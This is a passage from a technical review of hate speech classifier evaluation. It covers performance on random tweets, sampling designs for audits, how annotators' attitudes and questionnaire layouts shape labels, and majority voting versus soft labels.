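With the best model for each language, average precision on random tweets was 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. The amount of training data does not explain the differences. The academic datasets contain about 590,000 labelled posts in English and 18,000 in French, yet Perspective scored nearly four times as high on French tweets as on English ones.

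Some of the drop from academic datasets to random tweets occurs because hateful posts are rarer in random tweets. About 31% of the posts in English hate speech datasets are hateful, so a random ranking would have an average precision of about 31%. Perspective scored less than twice that. On the random English tweets, 0.4% of which were hateful, it scored 10.1%, about 25 times the chance level. These ratios don't measure skill fairly either, because even a perfect ranking would score only about three times the chance level on a dataset that is 31% hateful. An auditor could separate the effect of rarity from the effect of different content by randomly deleting hateful posts from the academic dataset until only 0.4% of its posts were hateful, then recalculating average precision.

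The low figure is still the one that matters for a moderator. No threshold could bring both precision and recall above 50% in any of the twelve samples.

### Insults, quotations and unfamiliar targets

Many of the false alarms were offensive tweets that did not attack any group. On average, they made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample, and in English, Arabic and Portuguese they outnumbered hateful tweets among the highest-scoring ones. Davidson and colleagues found the same confusion between offensive and hateful tweets in 2017. It hurts performance more on ordinary posts because offensive tweets outnumber hateful ones there, by ratios ranging from 2.5 to 1 in French to 19 to 1 in Portuguese. The classifiers also gave high scores to neutral tweets that quoted hate speech to question it, and to replies that annotators could not judge without seeing the conversation.

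Among the hateful tweets that the classifiers missed, attacks on political groups were over-represented in ten of the twelve samples and attacks on gender groups in seven. Political hate is common on Twitter (66% of the hate in the German sample), but few academic datasets cover it. Tonneau and colleagues found that average precision correlated strongly (r = 0.76) with how closely the targets studied in datasets matched the targets of hate in each sample, but not significantly with the number of labelled posts. This suggests that collecting posts about neglected targets would help more than collecting more posts of the usual kind, though the evidence comes from only twelve samples, some of which share training data.

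It also reflects how the annotators defined hate speech. They counted "Greens are vermin" as hate speech, whereas many datasets and platform rules exclude political groups from their definitions. A classifier that doesn't flag the sentence may be correct under the definition it was trained on.

HateDay is also limited to the text of tweets from a single day on one platform. The Kenyan sample contains only 31 hateful tweets, so a few unusual ones could change the result noticeably. Majority-vote labels can also be misleading when hate is this rare. If the majority wrongly marked 0.1% of harmless tweets as hateful, that would add about 20 false examples to each sample.

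The test also put the two language models at a disadvantage. The prompt did not define hate speech. The researchers asked each model about each tweet three times and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score. This score has only four possible values, so thousands of tweets were tied. The models' average precision of 0.8% to 13.4% is therefore weak evidence of how larger models or better prompts would perform.

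### Nigerian tweets

Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024), in *NAIJAHATE*, found a similar gap on Nigerian Twitter. They labelled 30,000 tweets drawn at random from the accounts of users in Nigeria, and only 49 (0.16%) were hateful. Their best models, fine-tuned on Nigerian tweets, had an average precision of 83% to 90% on test sets with many hateful tweets, but about 34% on the random tweets.

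Models made for other places did far worse. A model trained on HateXplain, a dataset of US English posts, scored 84.2% on held-out HateXplain posts but 0.6% on the random Nigerian tweets. For example, it gave high scores to tweets containing "ya k*ke", which means "How are you" in Hausa but includes a word spelled like an American antisemitic slur. Perspective scored 4.3% and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 3.1% on the same tweets.

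The classifier trained on local data also outperformed Perspective on HateDay's separate Nigerian sample, scoring 30.9% against 8.6%. However, HateDay's guidelines drew on the definition used to train the local classifier, which would have favoured it.

### Does a stronger model close the gap?

The newest representative test includes a much more capable language model. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) labelled 540,000 tweets from the same day as HateDay, using Twitter's rules at the time. Average prevalence across the eight languages was 0.29%, less than half of HateDay's figure. In German it was 0.25%, compared with 1.0% in HateDay, probably in large part because Twitter's list of protected groups did not include political ones. A stricter definition lowers prevalence, and therefore precision, even if the classifier's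 error rates stay the same. The hypothetical classifier from the start of this section would have a precision of about 10% at this prevalence.

Although GPT-5.1 is far larger than the other classifiers, it reached high recall on these tweets only with very low precision. Perspective was again the best of the others in every language, with an average precision between 2% (Turkish) and 31% (French).

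The researchers used one prompt and took one yes-or-no answer per tweet, so the test does not show how well such models could do. They also told GPT-5.1 to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, while the annotators' definition covered direct attacks and the promotion of violence. Some of the model's false positives may have fitted the prompt but not the annotators' definition.

Classifiers can still help human moderators decide what to read first. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. The share of all posts that moderators must read is:

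share to review = recall × prevalence / precision

For the imaginary classifier, this share is 0.8 × 0.007 / 0.22, or about 2.5% of posts. With real classifiers, moderators would have to read more. In HateDay, they would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones, which for English is about 5.1 million tweets a day. With the best NaijaHate model, reading the highest-scoring 1% of tweets would catch 60% of the hateful ones, and reading the top 10% would catch only 76%.

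### Finding rare hate with less distortion

About 94% of the hateful tweets in the NaijaHate random sample contained none of the 134 keywords the researchers had chosen for collecting training data, so searching for those keywords would have missed most of the hate on Nigerian Twitter. Three other methods for finding rare posts rely less on a word list.

**Pooling** comes from research on search engines, where few documents are relevant to any one query. For *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) collected a large random sample of tweets and trained five kinds of classifier on each of five existing datasets. A tweet went into the pool if any of the resulting models scored it above a set threshold. Annotators labeled 4,999 tweets drawn at random from the pool and found about 14% hateful.

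For every 100 hateful tweets that contained a word from a list of slurs and swear words, the pooled dataset had 14.6 that did not, compared with 10.4 in Founta's data. The gain is modest and depends on the list, since nearly half of Founta's hateful tweets had no match in Yin and Zubiaga's lists. Pooling also cannot find hate that all the models fail to detect, and the models were trained on datasets built largely by keyword search.

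**Active learning** needs only a few labelled posts to start. A model trains on them and scores the unlabelled posts, annotators label those it scores as most likely to be hateful, and the model retrains on the enlarged set. This repeats until the budget is spent. Rahman and colleagues simulated the process on their pooled tweets, starting with ten labelled ones, and found about 80% of the hateful tweets after labelling half the pool. This suggests that active learning can reduce the labelling needed, but the simulation could only choose tweets already in the pool, so it doesn't show whether the method finds new kinds of hate.

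NaijaHate used 25 rounds of active learning, with 100 tweets each, on a random sample of 100 million tweets. Of the hateful tweets found this way, 72.5% contained none of the study's keywords, compared with 7.5% in its keyword sample. Models trained on tweets selected by active learning also did better on the random test set than models trained on the same number of tweets from the keyword search.

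Neither pooling nor active learning produces a fair test set, because nobody knows how likely each post was to be included. The NaijaHate team also pooled the top-scoring tweets from ten models. Half of these tweets were hateful, and the models the team tested had an average precision of about 82% on the pooled tweets, compared with 21% on the random sample.

**Stratified sampling with known weights**, the method behind the sample of tweets about women journalists and politicians, does allow a fair test. The auditor sorts posts into groups, called strata, usually by a classifier's score, and labels a random sample from each. If stratum h contains N_h of the N posts, and a share p_h of its labelled posts are hateful, the estimated prevalence is:

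p = sum over all strata of (N_h / N) × p_h

Here is an invented example with a million posts:

| Stratum | Posts | Labelled | Hateful among labelled | Estimated hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of scores | 10,000 | 500 | 170 | 3,400 |
| Next 9% | 90,000 | 500 | 15 | 2,700 |
| Bottom 90% | 900,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 900 |

In the labelled sample, 9.3% of posts are hateful, but in the whole million an estimated 7,000 are, or 0.7%. If the platform removes the top-scoring 1% of posts, its precision is 34% and its recall is 3,400 / 7,000, or about 49%. Each labelled post in the bottom stratum represents 900 posts, so if the annotators had found two hateful posts there instead of one, the estimated prevalence would have been 0.79%.

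*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) recommends this method for the reports that EU law requires from platforms. A poor classifier makes the strata less useful and the estimate less precise, but does not bias it, because people still judge a random sample from every stratum. In tests on news comments, the best version needed up to half as many labels as simple random sampling. On six Reddit communities, it saved between 15% and 42% of the labels.

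### How large must a random-sample audit be?

At a prevalence of 0.7%, an auditor needs about 14,300 random posts (100 / 0.007) to find 100 hateful ones on average, and about 16,700 for a 95% chance of finding at least 100. The average rises to about 34,500 posts at the 0.29% prevalence under Twitter's rules, and to 62,500 at NaijaHate's 0.16%. Having three annotators label each post triples the number of judgements.

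A hundred hateful posts are enough for a rough estimate of recall. If the classifier catches 80 of them, the 95% margin is about 8 percentage points either way. The same sample contains more than 14,000 harmless posts, so a false positive rate of 2% would have a margin of about 0.2 points. Estimating prevalence to within a fifth of its true value requires about 13,600 posts, according to the formula that Wei and colleagues use.

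The auditor should first decide which posts the results are meant to represent, such as all original posts in one language during a particular week, and sample from all of them without using keywords. Annotators should label the sample without seeing the classifier's scores. The auditor then runs the classifier at the threshold the platform would use, calculates recall, precision and the false positive rate with their margins of error, and reads the posts it misclassified. The sample will not include posts that the platform removed before collection, which happened about ten minutes after posting for the HateDay tweets.

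A random sample of posts does not represent what people see. In the 2026 study, two thirds of the hateful tweets had received no likes, replies or shares after ten minutes, while the most popular 11% accounted for 80% of that engagement. Tonneau and colleagues therefore drew additional samples, selecting tweets with probability proportional to their engagement. These samples better represent what people see but exclude all tweets with no engagement.

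Repeating the whole audit every week would be expensive, but *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) offers a cheaper way to track how common toxic comments are. It uses one labelled sample to estimate how a classifier's scores relate to human judgements, then estimates prevalence for each week of a year from the scores alone. This requires an assumption about what stays the same over time. It could be the likelihood that a comment with a given score is toxic, or it could be the spread of scores within toxic comments and within harmless ones, while their proportions change. The paper reports estimates under both assumptions because the choice can affect the result.

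An audit of bias needs far more posts than an audit of overall performance because it has to estimate errors separately for each group. If 0.7% of posts are hateful and a tenth of those attack one group, an auditor needs about 143,000 random posts to find 100 attacks on that group. Comparing false positives takes fewer posts, since the auditor can randomly sample the posts that mention each group, most of which will usually be harmless. For false negatives, stratified sampling is more practical. The auditor labels extra posts that mention the group, plus a smaller random sample of the rest to catch attacks that never name it.

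## How far do labels depend on the annotators and their instructions?

An audit can select posts at random, but people still have to decide which ones are hateful. The same classifier would have different measured error rates if other annotators, or the same annotators with a different questionnaire, labeled the posts differently.

### Who finds a post offensive?

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black but contained no swearing, such as "Where is white history month?" Five were in African American English (AAE), with no swearing or racism, and five contained swear words but attacked nobody. Participants rated how offensive and how racist each post seemed, without a definition to follow. The participants were 85% white and 13% Black, and 59% were liberal and 29% conservative.

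The annotators also answered questions about seven attitudes. To measure racist beliefs, they were given a scale from psychology with questions such as whether racial minorities are "getting too demanding in their push for equal rights." Another of the attitudes was language purism, the belief that there is one correct way to use English.

A second study came closer to the way researchers usually build datasets. It had more posts (571, from Founta's data and one other dataset) but only 173 participants, who gave 3,171 ratings. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post, and a single question replaced each attitude scale. For the anti-Black posts, the associations were:

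| Annotator's attitude | Offensive, study 1 (r) | Racist, study 1 (r) | Offensive, study 2 (β) | Racist, study 2 (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.12* | 0.15 |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 | – | −0.14* |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | – | – |
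| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 | – | – |
| Language purism | −0.15 | −0.17 | – | – |

A dash means no significant association, and an asterisk means one that narrowly missed significance.

In the first study, people with stronger racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, so this one scale accounts for about a quarter of the variation in people's average ratings of the five posts. It would account for less of the variation in single ratings, because averaging removes some of their randomness. Racist beliefs also correlated strongly with conservative politics (0.70) and with the belief that hate speech does harm (−0.71), so the study can't show which attitude is responsible. Race mattered less, with Black participants rating the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white participants 3.59.

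The second study's figures are regression coefficients, so their sizes can't be compared directly with the correlations. Still, far fewer attitudes had a detectable effect in that study. Single questions measure attitudes less reliably than full scales, and there were fewer participants to compare.

The pattern was reversed for posts in AAE, which conservatives in the second study rated as more offensive (β = 0.14) and more racist (0.21). The gap in racism ratings was larger for posts containing "n*gga" (0.47). In the first study, the only significant association was between racist beliefs and ratings of racism, and it was very weak (r = 0.09). Black and white annotators did not differ significantly on these posts in either study, so recruiting more Black annotators might not change the labels much. Sap and colleagues suggest priming annotators to recognise that the dialect is not toxic in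 itself, as an earlier experiment had done.

Sap and colleagues then checked whose ratings Perspective API's October 2021 scores resembled. For each attitude, they split the second study's participants into those above and below the average and correlated each group's ratings with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, the correlation with racism ratings was 0.29 among people high in racist beliefs and 0.17 among people low in them. They infer that Perspective scores anti-Black posts too low, much as people high in racist beliefs do.

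This evidence is weak because the gap was not quite significant (p = 0.056) and was one of 80 comparisons. A correlation also measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it can't show that Perspective's scores were too low. The clearest difference was for posts in AAE, where Perspective's scores tracked women's racism ratings more closely than men's (a gap of 0.22, p < 0.001).

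### Stereotypes in annotators, datasets and classifiers

Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, looked for stereotypes in individual annotators, a dataset's majority labels and classifier errors. They used two dimensions from social psychology, how warm and how competent people think a group is.

In their first study, 857 American adults read a short definition of hate speech and labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each of eight groups. Earlier annotators had disagreed about all 56 posts. Participants also rated a typical member of each group from 1 to 8 on intelligence, as a measure of competence, and on three traits used to measure warmth.

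Each extra point a participant gave a group for competence was associated with 3% more hate labels on posts about that group, so someone who rated a group 8 would apply about 23% more hate labels than someone who rated it 1. Each point also lowered the odds of disagreeing with other participants by about 25%. Warmth ratings had no significant effect. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that people tend to ignore attacks on groups they consider incompetent.

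The second study analysed the 5,535 posts that named at least one social group in the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of 27,665 posts labelled by 18 trained annotators. The researchers did not know these annotators' own stereotypes, so they estimated society's stereotypes from word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. A group's competence score was the average similarity between its name and 192 words about competence. Annotators again disagreed less about posts that named groups with high scores, but they labelled those posts as hateful less often, the reverse of the first study's finding.

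The trained annotators were mostly young, educated and liberal, and their training had stressed the effects of hate speech on marginalised groups, which might explain the reversal. Gab users may instead have attacked the low-scoring groups more, in which case the majority labels could be right. The study has no other labels to compare, so it can't show whether a label is biased or correct.

In the third study, the researchers trained BERT, a similar model called RoBERTa and a simpler word-based classifier on a random 80% of the corpus and tested them on the rest, repeating this 100 times. All three classifiers made more false positives on posts that named groups with low warmth and competence scores. False negatives showed no consistent pattern.

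The researchers divided each group's false positives by all posts naming the group, not just the harmless ones, so their ratios are not false positive rates. This probably hides part of the pattern, because the groups with low competence scores had fewer harmless posts to flag.

The first study measured individuals' beliefs, while the other two measured associations in Wikipedia's language, so together they do not trace a single stereotype from annotators' beliefs to a classifier's errors. BERT could have picked up similar associations from its own training text, or learned from the corpus that certain group names usually appear in attacks.

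### Classifiers trained on different groups' labels

A more direct test is to compare how different groups of people label the same posts. Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, did this with Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had labelled for personal attacks, which are not always hate speech. To study gender, for example, they took comments labelled by at least six men and six women. They made one set of labels from six men, one from six women and one from three of each.

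They trained 20 classifiers on each set, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and drew new annotators each time. The average F1 scores were:

| Training labels from | Own group's test labels | Other group's test labels | Mixed test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.829 |
| Women | 0.859 | 0.846 | 0.838 |
| Native English speakers | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.816 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.786 | 0.768 | 0.764 |
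| Under 30 | 0.853 | 0.833 | 0.863 |
| Over 30 | 0.870 | 0.858 | 0.883 |
| High school or less | 0.885 | 0.861 | 0.873 |
| More than high school | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.839 |

On the mixed labels, the differences by first language, age and education were significant (p of 0.001 or less), but the difference between men and women was not (p = 0.83). These p-values don't measure the size of the effects. With twenty runs on the same comments, even a small difference can be highly significant, and the age gap was only 0.02.

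Al Kuwatly and colleagues conclude that the groups perceive attacks differently. If the groups differed only in their standards, the classifier trained on a group's labels should be the best at predicting that group's test labels. But classifiers trained on native speakers' labels did better than those trained on non-native speakers' labels, even on non-native speakers' test labels (0.818 to 0.786). This fits the paper's other explanation for the language gap, that non-native speakers missed some attacks. Similarly, labels from people over 30 produced the better classifier on both age groups' test labels, and labels from people with less education did so on both education groups' test labels. An auditor should therefore look at the results for every pairing of training and test groups before concluding that two groups hold different norms.

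### Instructions are a separate cause

The same annotators can produce different labels if the task changes. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In the prescriptive approach, the guidelines set out one belief about what counts as hate speech, and annotators apply it whether or not they share it. In the descriptive approach, annotators give their own judgements, and the dataset records how those judgements vary.

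*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) illustrates the choice with a planned dataset of posts about sexual minorities. If a platform will use it for moderation, the guidelines should be prescriptive, with examples that settle borderline cases and precise rules that take account of local hate speech law. If researchers want to study differences of opinion, they can define hate loosely and ask annotators, "In your opinion, do you consider this text hateful towards sexual minorities?"

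Under prescriptive guidelines, two conflicting labels show that an annotator made a mistake or that the rules are unclear, whereas under descriptive guidelines both labels can be accurate reports of what the annotators think. Sap's studies used descriptive guidelines, so they show how perceptions vary with attitudes but not how much of that variation would remain under detailed rules.

Annotators also respond to features of the questionnaire that nobody intended as instructions. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) used 3,000 tweets from Davidson's dataset and randomly assigned each of 917 annotators to one of five questionnaire layouts. All the annotators saw the same definitions and examples, and each layout produced three sets of labels per tweet.

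| Layout | Labelled offensive (%) | Labelled hate speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| Hate speech, then offensive language, for each tweet | 58.8 | 29.6 |
| Offensive language, then hate speech, for each tweet | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4 | 33.5 |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0 | 31.8 |

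Annotators chose "hate speech" a quarter more often in the fourth layout than in the first. Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the annotators caused this. With both options on one screen, people may have ticked one and moved on, or they may have thought harder about the difference between hate and offence. Kern and colleagues could not separate these explanations. In the last two layouts, annotators went through up to 50 tweets twice, so fatigue may also have affected their answers.

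Kern's team describes an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues that found a larger effect of question order. Annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the question about hate speech came first, 41.3% when both questions appeared on the same screen, and under 40% when the question about offensive language came first.

Kern and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT ten times on the labels from each layout. When they tested the hate speech models on labels from all five layouts, average balanced accuracy (the mean of a model's accuracy on hateful labels and its accuracy on non-hateful labels) ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. Models did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from the others. The layout clearly changed the labels, but it had a modest effect on the classifiers' balanced accuracy. It might still have changed errors on posts about particular groups, which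 Kern and colleagues did not measure.

### How much depends on the group, and how much on the person?

Two annotators can disagree because they belong to different groups or simply because they are different people. A mixed-effects model tries to separate the two. Suppose y_ij is 1 if annotator j labels post i as hateful and 0 otherwise. A simple version is:

log-odds(y_ij = 1) = β₀ + β₁G_j + u_i + v_j

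Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "hateful" to the probability of "not hateful". G_j is 1 if the annotator belongs to the group under study and 0 otherwise, so β₁ is the average difference in log-odds between the groups. The term u_i raises or lowers the log-odds for everyone who reads post i, and v_j does so for every post that annotator j reads. The model treats both as random draws around zero and estimates how widely they vary.

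*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) fits a larger version of this model to sexism labels for 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each labelled by six people. The estimated variance was 33.72 between tweets, 5.54 between annotators and 0.30 between languages. The researchers report that demographics account for only 8% of the variation in labels.

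The 8%, however, is the variance left over in a single label, not a measure of demographics. In this kind of model, that leftover variance is always π²/3, or about 3.29, which brings the total to 42.85. The shares are then 79% for tweets, 13% for individual annotators, 1% for language and 8% for the leftover. The calculation leaves out the demographic terms.

Their other estimates do support the view that individual annotators differ more than most groups do. Neither gender nor age had a significant effect, whereas two annotators with the same demographic profile who are one standard deviation apart (2.35 on the log-odds scale) differ about tenfold in their odds of calling a tweet sexist. Some group differences were also large. Annotators in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of those in Europe, though Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of white ones. If many of the annotators in Africa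 were also Black, these two effects will be hard to separate.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, provide the broadest counter-evidence. They analysed four English datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive language with models that gave every post and every annotator a separate baseline. In the two datasets they analysed whole, no characteristic of the annotators had a clear effect on its own. They split the annotators of the third dataset into two halves, and the only characteristic with a clear effect on its own in both was how much people valued protecting others from harm. In the fourth, the clear effects in every subset came from what annotators thought should happen to the particular comment, such as whether the site should remove it.

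Some effects appeared only for certain posts. In one dataset, the number of hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. In another, women seemed to give higher ratings to posts containing slurs related to prostitution. An average over all posts can hide such differences. But when Maurer and colleagues split one dataset's annotators into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both, so a single dataset is weak evidence for any one effect.

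Their method is deliberately cautious, since it pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero. They also repeated Pei and Jurgens' analysis of 1,500 Reddit comments with and without annotator baselines. Without the baselines, Black annotators rated comments 0.18 points more offensive on a five-point scale than the comparison group, with a standard error of 0.04. Adding the baselines barely changed the difference, to 0.19 points, but raised the standard error to 0.16, so the result was no longer significant.

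The estimated difference hardly changed, but its uncertainty grew by a factor of about 3.6, because the first model treated roughly 50 ratings by each of 262 people as if they were independent. The corrected 95% interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.50, which is consistent with no difference or with one of half a point. The dataset has too few people to settle the question. Sap's first study does not have this problem, because it used one average per participant for each type of post.

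### A label audit

An auditor can combine these designs to find out whether annotators, instructions or both cause a gap. The auditor first decides whether the labels should be prescriptive or descriptive, then chooses the kinds of posts the classifier handles badly, such as harmless and hateful posts that mention Muslims, along with comparison posts that don't.

People from every annotator group should label every post, as in Sap's second study, and posts should be assigned at random within each group. Otherwise, differences between posts can look like differences between annotators. In one of Maurer's datasets, Hindu annotators seemed to give lower ratings to posts with many misspellings or non-standard words, apparently because of which posts they happened to receive.

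When comparing groups of annotators, the number of people matters more than the number of labels from each. If annotators vary as much as Mohammadi's did, comparing two groups of 20 gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 in log-odds, however many posts they read, so even a fourfold difference in odds could be chance. With 500 people in each group, the margin would be about 0.3, small enough to detect a difference of roughly a third in the odds.

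To test how much labels depend on the instructions, the auditor has a subset of the data relabeled, randomly giving some annotators in each group the old instructions and others new ones. The new instructions might, for example, explain that quoting a slur to condemn it is not hate speech. The auditor needs fresh labels under the old instructions because comparing the new labels only with the original ones would mix the effect of the instructions with ordinary variation between annotators.

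**Fit the model.** The auditor can now add the type of post and the instructions to the simple equation:

log-odds(y_ij = 1) = β₀ + β₁G_j + β₂C_i + β₃G_jC_i + β₄N_j + β₅N_jC_i + u_i + v_j + w_jC_i

C_i is 1 if the post mentions Muslims, and N_j is 1 if the annotator has the new instructions.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | log-odds of a hate label for a typical comparison post, from a typical annotator outside group G with the old instructions |
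| β₁G_j | how much more readily group G labels comparison posts as hateful |
| β₂C_i | how much more readily annotators outside G, with the old instructions, label posts that mention Muslims as hateful |
| β₃G_jC_i | how much this gap between post types differs for group G |
| β₄N_j | effect of the new instructions on comparison posts |
| β₅N_jC_i | additional effect of the new instructions on posts that mention Muslims |
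| u_i | how hateful post i seems to annotators in general |
| v_j | how readily annotator j uses the hate label |
| w_jC_i | annotator j's personal reaction to posts that mention Muslims |

Suppose β₀ is −2, β₁ is 0, β₂ is 0.5 and β₃ is 0.8. Under the old instructions, typical annotators in both groups have a 12% chance of labelling a typical comparison post as hateful. For a post that mentions Muslims, the chance is 18% for annotators outside group G and 33% for those in it. The last term, w_jC_i, keeps the strong reactions of a few annotators from being mistaken for a group difference. Maurer and colleagues left such terms out because their models were already too large to compute with them included.

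A large β₃ points to the choice of annotators, and a large β₅ points to the instructions. If only β₂ is large, the posts may really be more hateful, or all the annotators may share the same bias. The model can't separate these two explanations, so people who know the community and the guidelines well should review a sample of the labels.

Finally, the auditor trains one version of the classifier on the old labels and another on the new labels for the same posts, repeats this with several random seeds, and runs both versions on a separate set of posts. The auditor can count how often the two versions disagree for each group without any reference labels, but comparing false positive rates requires test labels made under both sets of instructions. If the version trained on the new labels has fewer false positives against both sets of test labels, the new training labels were probably more consistent.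 If it improves only against the new test labels, the instructions have changed the standard, and the platform has to decide which standard it wants.

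## Should disagreement between annotators be averaged away?

Dataset makers usually settle disagreement by majority vote. If three people label a post, the label with at least two votes becomes the reference label, and any dissenting vote is left out of the training data. This works well if each post has one correct label and annotators make independent mistakes. Three annotators who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. But if they disagree because they judge the post differently, majority voting makes the more common view among them the label.

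Imagine a pool of annotators in which 80% belong to group A and 20% to group B. Members of A flag a certain post as hateful with probability 0.3, and members of B with probability 0.9. A randomly chosen annotator flags it with probability p = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. The chance that at least two of three do so is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.38

Three annotators from B would label the post hateful about 97% of the time. The result depends heavily on who happens to be on the panel:

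| Members of B among the three | Share of panels (%) | Chance of a "hateful" majority (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.2 | 21.6 |
| 1 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 86.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 97.2 |

Hiring more annotators from the same pool makes the problem worse for post B, because only 42% of votes are for "hateful". A majority of five random annotators would label the post hateful about 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 would do so about 5% of the time.

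Majority labels can also make a classifier look better than it is. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, cite earlier work on toxic comments in which a classifier's ROC AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the evaluation took account of people outside the majority. (ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one.)

### Measuring agreement

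Two people who label posts at random will still agree on some of them, so researchers usually correct for chance. Cohen's kappa does this for two annotators:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of posts on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Here is an invented example with 100 posts:

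| | Second annotator: hateful | Second annotator: not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: hateful | 20 | 10 |
| First annotator: not hateful | 5 | 65 |

The annotators agree on 85 posts, so p_o is 0.85. The first calls 30% of posts hateful and the second 25%, so p_e is 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.60. Kappa is therefore 0.25 / 0.40, or about 0.63.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled at random. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. On a rating scale, it can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 1 and 2. For the table above, alpha is also about 0.63.

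*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) notes that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators review 100 posts. Both flag one post, and each flags two more that the other does not. They agree on 96 posts, but kappa is only 0.31. The low kappa reflects real disagreement, since they agreed on only one of the five posts that either of them flagged. For the same reason, the 93.4% unanimity on HateDay's random tweets is a poor measure of how well the annotators agreed on the few hateful ones.

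Kappa is often modest for hate speech. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives a value of 0.46 for HateXplain, which by convention counts as moderate.

High agreement between annotators does not show that their labels are right. Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022), in *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, imagine three annotators who all agree that cats are better than dogs. Their agreement is perfect, but it reflects a shared preference. Similarly, annotators who all mistake reclaimed slurs for attacks will agree on the wrong labels for those posts.

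Selecting annotators for high agreement can increase bias. In the imaginary pool, hiring only from group A would raise the chance that two annotators agree about the post from 51% to 58%, and lower the chance of a "hateful" majority from 38% to 22%.

### Four causes of disagreement

*From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) compares several taxonomies of disagreement. The causes they list include annotator error, ambiguous text, imprecise annotation schemes and personal opinion. Each calls for a different remedy, and an auditor can look for different evidence of each:

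| Cause | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | An annotator gets obvious posts wrong and contradicts their own earlier labels | Retrain or replace the annotator |
| Ambiguous text | Every group splits over the same posts, and people agree more once they see the conversation | Supply the context, or record the uncertainty |
| Unclear rules | Annotators read the guidelines differently, and those who receive a clearer version at random agree more | Rewrite the guidelines and relabel |
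| Differing values | The same people keep dissenting in the same direction, repeat their labels consistently and still disagree under clear rules | Decide whose judgement should count |

In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) used two of these checks on a sexism dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect. The researchers mixed in 450 comments with obvious labels, and every annotator got at least 95% of theirs right. When annotators saw a comment again in a later batch, they repeated their earlier label 93.4% of the time on average. Yet one Moroccan annotator labelled 33% of comments sexist and another labelled 55%.

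The three annotators split on 34.1% of the comments, so two picked at random would disagree about 23% of the time. An annotator disagreed with their own earlier label only 6.6% of the time. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that the annotators had different thresholds for sexism, but caution that the obvious comments did not test borderline judgements.

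Some dataset makers drop the posts that annotators disagree about. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) advises against this for offensive language, because it found that low-agreement posts still helped train classifiers and that the labels on those posts were not random.

### Soft labels and one output per annotator

A soft label is the share of annotators, s, who called a post hateful. If the model's predicted probability is ŝ, training minimises the cross-entropy:

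loss = −s log ŝ − (1 − s) log(1 − ŝ)

When two of three annotators call a post hateful, majority voting sets the label s to 1, and training pushes the prediction ŝ towards 1. A soft label sets s to 2/3, the share of annotators who flagged the post, so the loss is lowest when ŝ is also 2/3. The model then learns how divided the annotators were, but not who disagreed. A large panel from the imaginary pool would produce a soft label of about 0.42, and so would a panel in which every member of both groups had a 42% chance of flagging the post.

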